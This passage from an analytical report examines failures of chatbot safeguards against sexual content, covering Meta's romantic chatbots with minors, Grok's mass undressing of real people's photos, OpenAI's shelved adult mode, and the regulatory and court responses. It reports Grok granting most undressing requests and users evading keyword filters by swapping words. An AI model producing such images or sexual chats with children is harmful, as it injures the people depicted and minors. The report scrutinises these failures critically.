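The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that, for that number, the jury had to count people under 18 who used the platforms because they didn't know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known, so it doesn't measure chatbot failures. The New Mexico Department of Justice's own summary of the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), lists deceptive safety claims, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks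 and addictive design among the state's allegations, but not chatbots.

Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned everyone that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). This defence would be incomplete for the chatbots, because parents would not learn from such a warning that the company's own standards permit a romantic conversation with their child.

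Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the second half of the case without a jury, ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, which brought the total to $942 million. A few paragraphs of the judgment deal with chatbots. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified that adults and adolescents could misuse them for sexualised interactions. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid concluded that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

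A judge made this finding after hearing both sides, so it carries more weight than the state's filing. It makes determined misuse a poor excuse, because a developer that can predict the misuse can prepare for it. But the paragraphs on chatbots do not cover who at Meta approved what, and the claim about Zuckerberg remains an allegation.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with New Mexico users under 18, and to stop adults there from simulating such conversations with a minor. The requirement to "prevent" goes further than the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI, which do not commit the companies to preventing such conversations. Meta must also file a progress report twice a year for five years, but the order does not require the reports to include a failure rate.

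The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with 51 other attorneys general. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called that deal historic but regretted that it did not directly ban romantic chatbots for minors. By then Torrez was drafting a state law to cover chatbots.

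### xAI's safety staff and their warnings

Throughout 2025, xAI's written policy banned sexualising children and showing real people in a pornographic manner. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (*Washington Post*, February 2026), describes what happened inside the company. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

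Two people said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. That team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. A small group of senior staff shared other important duties, including product safety and model behavior. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, about three weeks before the "Edit Image" button appeared on X.

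Management at X ignored repeated warnings from its safety teams that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people. Staff also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X had mainly relied on hash matching to catch child abuse images, which didn't cover newly edited pictures, and some employees apparently understood this gap. Users had also noticed the problem, and in June 2025 a post on X about Grok's edits of women's photographs received more than 27 million views.

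Former employees also describe a deliberate change in how xAI trained Grok, which more staff would not have fixed. The company had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that Grok would not learn to make it, but that had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. An employee who worked on audio described regular training on sexually explicit conversations. In the spring, xAI had asked members of the team that does this work to sign a waiver accepting that they would see sexual and disturbing content. The *Post* obtained a copy of the waiver, so the evidence for it goes beyond employees' recollections.

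The person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, starting in the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is one worker's recollection of the requests they happened to see, which may not be representative. But it is closer to an internal compliance rate than any published count, and it is close to the 82% that Reuters reporters measured in January 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, Grok was already failing systematically months before the surge, and workers paid by xAI could see the failures.

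*Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) summarises a second set of accounts, which former employees gave to The Verge. One claimed Musk was "actively" working to make Grok "more unhinged". Both outlets relied partly on unnamed people, some of whom may have spoken to both, so the reports can't count as two independent confirmations. At least 11 engineers and two co-founders said that week that they were leaving, and people who leave a company may describe it harshly. Musk suggested the departures were part of a reorganisation.

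Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom users had targeted with Grok's images, told the *Post* that Musk used to show her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". St. Clair is in a custody dispute with Musk, which gives her a reason to be hostile, but her account of direction from xAI's leadership matches that of the former employees.

Neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's detailed questions. In January, Musk had said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes causes something unexpected, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately. A product that complied with nine in ten requests would not fit this description of rare failures. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models to detect abuse and child-safety violations.

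Lack of staff can undermine a rule at a much larger company too. At the New Mexico trial, Jonathan Talley, commander of the state's unit on internet crimes against children, testified about the reports that Meta sends through NCMEC. Police needed a warrant to view the contents of about 75% of those concerning New Mexico, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. Talley called most of Meta's reports "junk tips". His testimony was about Meta's social networks, not its chatbots, but it illustrates how a company can report on a huge scale and leave much of the checking to the police.

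### What a permissive mode asks of the filters

xAI deliberately offered Grok's "spicy" mode for images and video, and advertised it. Its parent company, SpaceX, had to file a document listing the risks to its business before selling shares to the public in 2026. The filing describes "Spicy" and a voice mode called "Unhinged" as features designed for "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. It lists "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the possible results, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*.

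An earlier version of SpaceX's IPO filing warned that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In the May version, SpaceX added that it had lost access to markets in the past and was defending several class actions, according to Zeff and Dave's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). They also report that the company had set aside more than $500 million for litigation, only part of which concerns Grok's images.

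The filing shows that xAI considered the mode riskier than its standard product and kept it. That isn't a confession, because lawyers list every risk they can think of in case shareholders sue over one the company left out. The filing also dates from after the scandal, so it can't show what xAI knew when it launched the mode in the summer of 2025.

An example with invented numbers shows where the extra risk comes from. Suppose that in one day users ask for a million sexual images of imaginary adults and 10,000 of children or real people. If the developer bans all sexual images, it needs only a nudity filter. A filter that catches 99% lets through 100 of the 10,000, and blocking the other million is not a mistake because those images are banned too.

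Now suppose that the developer permits the imaginary adults. The filter has to pick out 10,000 forbidden images from among a million permitted ones that look much like them. If it catches 90% of the forbidden images and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted ones, it lets through 1,000 forbidden images, ten times as many as before, and blocks 50,000 that users were entitled to. Those users may be paying for the mode, so the developer has a reason to raise the threshold for flagging an image, which would let still more forbidden images through.

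In this example, the developer changed one rule, and a check that had been good enough became inadequate, even though nobody had weakened a filter or ignored a warning.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI also planned to permit more sexual content, but its advisers objected before it had released any. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the mode would have allowed adults to have sexually explicit conversations in text only. The filters would therefore not have had to tell real people from imaginary ones in pictures, but the main difficulty was keeping children out.

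OpenAI had recently appointed a council of outside experts on wellbeing. It had said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise but the company would make the decisions. In January 2026 the members unanimously opposed the plan for an erotic mode. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

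They had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI's age-prediction system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, The Decoder reports. That would be around 12 million children a week in the wrong group. In the earlier calculation for sexual requests, an adult version that grants 90% and a teenage version that wrongly grants 1% would together give

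0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 11.7%

of minors' requests. The real share might have been lower, because OpenAI intended to open the mode only to people who passed an age check, as LatestLY notes. A child whom the system took for an adult might still have failed that check.

OpenAI delayed the launch twice. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The reports don't show whose objections influenced the decision most. OpenAI shut down its Sora video app the same week, so it may have been cutting back for other reasons. According to The Decoder's article, OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a date but insisted that the mode was still coming, so the decision was not a change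 of principle.

OpenAI's record does not prove that it listens to its safety advisers more than Meta or xAI listens to theirs. Altman announced the feature without telling the company's staff, and one former employee reportedly linked their departure to objections they had raised. But before any child could use the feature, OpenAI's own figures showed that the age checks failed, and the company did not launch it.

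### The case for adult content, and the money in it

Developers have a serious argument for permitting lawful sexual content. Altman argues that strict limits made sense at first, but the company should now "treat adult users like adults". The summary of Zuckerberg's meeting mentions "choice and non-censorship", and Musk compared Grok's limits on nudity with those of an R-rated film. Erotic fiction about imaginary adults is legal in many countries and exposes no real person. A filter that blocks everything sexual will also block novelists, sex educators and survivors of abuse, and some of the people it blocks will go to services with fewer protections.

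This argument is persuasive for text about fictional adults, if the age checks work. But it doesn't justify what the Meta and xAI documents and accounts describe, because adults can read erotica without a chatbot flirting with children or anyone digitally undressing a stranger in a photograph.

Permissiveness can also attract users. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in meeting after meeting during 2025, Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend talking to Grok. The reporters also obtained the system instructions for xAI's companion characters. One character was to be possessive, jealous and sexually forward, and another was to leave users "wanting more". Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026, at the height of the undressing scandal, than in the same part of December.

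The downloads came after xAI loosened its rules and followed worldwide publicity, so they don't show why it made the change. The companion instructions are better evidence of motive because xAI wrote them before the scandal, for its own product and not for the public. But they concern conversations with invented characters and contain no instruction for Grok to undress real people.

Money can also be a reason for caution, as OpenAI's investors and SpaceX's legal reserve suggest. But the gains usually come much sooner than the costs. Within weeks, Grok climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps to the top ten. Meta released its companions in early 2024, and in August 2026 a court first ordered it to keep them from having romantic conversations with minors. The settlement that followed, which covered far more than chatbots, was worth roughly 1% of Meta's market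 value.

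## What official investigations found

The findings that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published on 11 June 2026 are the fullest official account so far of the failure of Grok's safeguards. X and xAI gave him a description of their safeguards, their risk assessments and a dated list of their repairs. Regulators have had fuller answers than reporters, who got the same three-word reply each time they asked xAI about Grok's images.

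Dufresne concluded that both companies had broken Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. They had used people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and no reasonable person would consider that use appropriate. Under this reading, a fake picture still counts as personal information because it appears to be about a particular person.

The commissioner relied on the companies' written answers and public sources, and the findings describe no test of Grok by the commissioner's staff. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the companies had written down and when, but much weaker evidence of how well any filter worked.

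The figures for the scale of the abuse come from the press and campaigners. The findings open with news reports of millions of explicit deepfakes of real, identifiable people. The January counts don't support that many, because they included images of imaginary people and ordinary swimwear. The legal conclusion doesn't depend on the number, since Dufresne took no position on the exact volume and relied on the companies not denying that the images existed.

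### The safeguards and the risk assessments

xAI told the commissioner that it had filtered both requests and results before the scandal, partly with classifiers that look for particular key words. It also moderated content and checked images against NCMEC's list and other lists of known abuse material. X had content policies, a complaints system and a procedure for removing posts that broke the rules. On paper, Grok had most of the layers that other image chatbots have.

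Keyword checks and hash lists, the two tools the findings describe most specifically, could not have stopped much of this abuse, because the requests could use ordinary words and the edited images were new. xAI may have had better classifiers that the findings don't describe. The findings include no miss rate for any layer.

Both companies had also written privacy impact assessments, in which a company sets out how a product could harm people's privacy and what it will do about that. The commissioner could read these documents, which outsiders had not seen. They covered the three access routes very unevenly:

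| Access route | Made images from | Assessment before the scandal | Block on sexualised deepfakes, according to xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | March 2025 | None of its own | 8 January 2026 |
| Grok on X | August 2024 | X assessed an older image model | 14 January 2026 |
| Grok app and website | December 2024 | xAI assessed Grok in general | 14 January 2026 |

X had assessed only Aurora, the image model that Grok used from December 2024. Grok Imagine replaced it in July 2025, but X did not add the new model to the assessment until March 2026. In the updated version, X cites the events of late December as evidence of "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", but Dufresne disagreed.

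xAI saw no need to assess the @Grok account separately, because the account processed no new kind of data and merely gave people another way to reach the same service. That is correct about the data, but it ignores the extra harm that @Grok did by posting its pictures in public.

xAI had foreseen the abuse itself. Its assessment acknowledged that somebody could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its safeguards, it relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, so that offenders would have to use accounts that xAI could close. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

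A limit of this kind might slow down a few persistent offenders, but it does not stop thousands of people who each ask once or twice. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered the possibility of such widespread, occasional misuse. Fontana and colleagues later found this pattern on the @Grok account, where most users with a confirmed case had only one. The limit was also irrelevant to that account, since users must log in to X to post a request to it.

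The "low" rating took the existing safeguards into account, so it was only as reliable as xAI's knowledge of how well they worked. If users make 10,000 forbidden requests a day, a 0.05% failure rate results in 5 images and an 80% failure rate results in 8,000. Knowing the product's actual rate requires measuring it, and the findings contain no mention of such a measurement.

### Eleven days, and a claim of "half"

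X says it started its crisis protocol on 28 December. Both companies then searched for images and requests that broke the rules, and took action against the users responsible. The first technical measures followed on 8 January, which the commissioner considered too late. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualised images covers almost the same period, from 29 December to 8 January.

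One measure X and xAI introduced on 8 January restricted image-making through @Grok to paying subscribers. This didn't require a new classifier, which takes time to train and test. The companies could also have switched off photo editing on the account for a few days.

xAI applied its block to @Grok first and to the other routes six days later. Starting with the public account made sense, because its pictures spread furthest. Still, the delay sits awkwardly with xAI's reason for not assessing @Grok separately. If the account was only another way to reach the same service, a repair to one route should have prompted an immediate check of the others.

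According to the findings, these measures "prevented" the forbidden images. That description comes from the companies, and outside evidence contradicts it if "prevented" means more than "made harder". Reuters reporters still obtained such images in most of their attempts later in January, and Fontana and colleagues confirmed many cases on the public account in February and March.

In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original number, so the number remaining is unknown. The reduction also doesn't show that the filters improved, because Grok may have made fewer images after the restriction to subscribers. For example, if Grok made 100,000 images in a week before the restriction, with 10,000 violations, and 30,000 in a week afterward, with 5,000 violations, the number of violations would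 have halved even though the share of images that broke the rules rose from 10% to 17%.

The claim could also understate the improvement. If X had found a fifth of all violations before the changes and two-fifths afterwards, and the number it found had halved, the true number would have fallen by three-quarters. Without the totals, the detection rate and the dates, readers cannot tell whether the figure overstates or understates the improvement. Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, presents X's unverified claim as fact, writing that the measures reduced incidents by 50%.

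X supplied one absolute number. By 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada, where about 8.8 million people used X each day. That number leaves out complaints that X did not uphold and pictures that nobody in Canada reported, so it is a very poor guide to how many Canadians Grok's users had targeted.

xAI admitted that it could not give even a similar number for the app and website because it had no reliable way to count violations there. Without such a count, a company can't know whether its repairs to a product have worked.

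### The companies' case

X and xAI disagreed with the findings. They argued that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate, and that the companies were taking all reasonable steps.

The first argument has some support. According to the companies, after the "Edit Image" button appeared, users discovered that seemingly harmless words could produce forbidden pictures. Users coached one another in public, so some were certainly trying to defeat the filters.

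But this explanation covers only part of the evidence. AI Forensics found that plain requests had been enough, and the Reuters reporters succeeded even though they told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented. The timing is also doubtful, because one person who worked on the image generator said Grok was already granting most requests to undress people in the spring of 2025, long before the button existed.

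Even where users disguised their requests, swapping one ordinary word for another is not a sophisticated attack. If this regularly works, the filter has a coverage gap because it recognises certain words rather than what people are asking for. xAI's own assessment had predicted malicious use, so the company had reason to prepare.

X argued that the user "initiated and determined" any use of personal information when asking @Grok for a picture. Both companies also argued that the law did not require them to obtain consent, because users make such images for personal and artistic purposes. The commissioner replied that the companies collect the photographs and requests under their own privacy policies, and that they built, host and offer the tool as a business.

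xAI has more control over the images Grok makes than the maker of ordinary photo-editing software has over its users' fakes, though this is the comparison that helps the companies most. Few people would hold the software's maker responsible for every fake, but the software typically runs on the user's computer, and its maker never learns what the user is doing. Grok receives each request and makes the picture on xAI's computers, and it can refuse. When the request goes to the public @Grok account, which belongs to xAI, that account also publishes the result. xAI told the commissioner that @Grok was in many ways "like any other user account on X", which would make xAI the user who posted the images.

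Both the company and the people who typed the requests can be responsible. Dufresne welcomed a Canadian bill that would make sexual deepfakes a crime, but told Bryant that relying on criminal law alone would be "reactive", because it applies only after someone has been harmed.

xAI listed several new measures as reasonable steps. It had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing, restricted free users, and begun checking social media sites for images that broke its rules. It was also developing a system to consider the context of a request. These measures are sensible, but they came months after the surge. The *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026) says the companies should have had their safeguards in place from the outset.

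The findings include a claim that the companies could have built a safer tool at comparable cost, but no cost figures. The rival chatbots that refused the Reuters reporters' requests are better evidence for this claim.

### Undemonstrated is not the same as ineffective

The commissioner found that the companies "have not, to date, demonstrated" that their new safeguards work, which leaves the burden of proof with the companies. Dufresne pointed out that they had written only that each measure "will improve" detection or aims to improve it. The finding does not establish whether the safeguards are poor or are good but unmeasured.

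X and xAI have no way to check whether the person in a picture consented, and the Canadian commissioner accepted that building one might be impractical for a general chatbot. But the commissioner concluded that the companies must then prevent sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people by other means, because they chose to release a tool that created the difficulty. At the time, xAI's terms did not clearly forbid such images when the person had agreed. The August 2026 policy forbids undressing real people, with or without consent.

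Dufresne told Bryant that the number had to fall to "almost zero, if not zero". No filter gets to zero at high volume, and Dufresne did not say what figure would count as almost zero.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused. Under Canadian law, the commissioner cannot order a suspension or impose a fine, and taking the companies to court would be slow and expensive.

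They agreed to an annual audit by an independent third party, covering all three access routes and including statistics on how well the safeguards work. They also promised regular monitoring for images that get past the safeguards, and quarterly reports with supporting evidence. If the auditors record both how many forbidden requests users make and how many succeed, they can calculate the success rate, which can't be worked out from a count of published images. The findings include no commitment to make that rate public.

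### The European investigations

The European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January 2026 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The case also covers X's use of Grok to recommend posts, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered the risk to be under control. Grok could not make images until August 2024, so its omission would mean little in any report X wrote before then but matters much more in later ones.

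Vergnolle says X had to assess Grok, even if X argues that Grok belongs to another company, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right for Grok on X, which X itself provides, and for an account that posts its pictures in X's threads. It is less obvious for the separate app and website.

X's report and xAI's privacy assessment both identified a serious danger, then mistakenly rated the risk low because of existing controls. Vergnolle goes further, writing that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The former employees' accounts partly support this, but risk reports can't establish a motive. Vergnolle also describes the estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children as CSAM, although the estimate included swimwear images.

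The Grok case was still pending in early December 2026. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still reply to those findings. At the same pace, the Grok case would reach that stage in the second half of 2028. One complaint against Meta is that it assessed the risk inadequately, so the Commission evidently treats a poor risk assessment as a possible breach in its own right. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

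In Britain, Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January 2026, but not xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images a chatbot creates for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. For pornographic images made this way, the Act requires only age checks. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, and xAI can't count that service's violations.

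Ofcom narrowed its case in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X had corrected a problem Ofcom found, which let some accounts without a verified age reach pornography and was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom is now concentrating on whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content. It has not yet issued even a provisional decision against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On the day it narrowed the case, Ofcom also reported that X was reviewing complaints faster, but this improvement concerned hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

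Unlike the Canadian commissioner, Ofcom planned to run its own tests of the product. Its *Transparency notice* describes research on X and on Grok on X in February and March 2026, for which staff would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The October update gives no results. When they appear, they could be the first official measurement of how Grok behaved after the January restrictions.

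Two data-protection authorities opened cases in February. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) is investigating both X and Grok's developer, xAI, which Ofcom is not investigating. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is investigating only X, over images that users made with Grok on the platform of people in the EU and neighbouring countries. Both announcements set out questions but contain no findings.

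### A court fight over what a developer must prevent

Minnesota has tried to settle the question of responsibility by law. Since 1 August 2026, a state statute has barred website operators and software developers from letting users generate realistic images of identifiable people that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

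xAI sued three days before the law took effect and argued that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. The US Justice Department supported the company. In September, the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge called the state's decision to target the providers of such tools "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology, and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images, as reported by Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

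On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law during xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought the law too broad, too vague or better left on hold. Frank rejected the idea that a state must leave the matter to users, but did so at a preliminary stage, and that reasoning currently has no practical effect.

The law would also miss much of what happened in January, because a picture edited to show a clothed woman in a bikini may show no intimate body part.

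### The EU's new prohibition

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to that particular use. A parallel clause covers CSAM, except where national law recognises a lawful reason for making it.

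A specialised undressing app is easy to classify, because forbidden images are its intended purpose. For a general chatbot, the ban applies only if two conditions hold:

1. The system's design or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

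So neither of the arguments that X and xAI made in Canada helps a developer much. A developer can't simply blame its users, because its safeguards have to account for foreseeable misuse, which presumably includes common attempts to get round a filter. But an occasional forbidden image doesn't make a chatbot illegal if its safeguards are adequate.

Organisations that use somebody else's AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. This could matter for Grok on X, which X offers using xAI's model. If X counts as a user of the system rather than its provider, the stricter test would apply only to xAI.

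Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The standard's clarity depends largely on the words "reproducible" and "reliably", for which the quoted provisions give no failure rate. A product that grants 45 of 55 requests clearly fails, but one that grants 125 of every 10,000 is harder to judge. A single request has a 1.25% chance of success, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 72% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. A developer could say that the outcome is rare, and a regulator could answer that any patient user can reproduce it.

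One good reason not to write a maximum failure rate into the law is that the rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose, so a developer could meet the limit by choosing easy ones. But a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover needs to know before release whether its product is legal. If it can't tell, it may block every edit of a person in a photograph, including harmless ones. The recitals that accompany the ban may help, and Jarovsky recommends reading them for clarification.

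The standard is especially hard to apply to CSAM because developers are expected to reliably prevent images that American law prohibits them from generating in tests.

The ban's wording on adults is also narrower than the scandal that prompted the debate. In the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users asked for more revealing clothing more often than for nudity or the removal of clothes. Unless regulators read "intimate parts" broadly, many of these images would fall outside the ban. The ban also explicitly exempts edits that don't expose more of a person's intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act already in the picture.

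Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision and suggests that vigorously enforcing the existing rules might have been better. The slow progress of the Digital Services Act case against X supports that concern, since a new prohibition achieves little if regulators take years to apply it. But that case is about the risks X created as a platform, while the new ban applies to the AI system itself, so it also covers images that someone makes in a private app and never posts.
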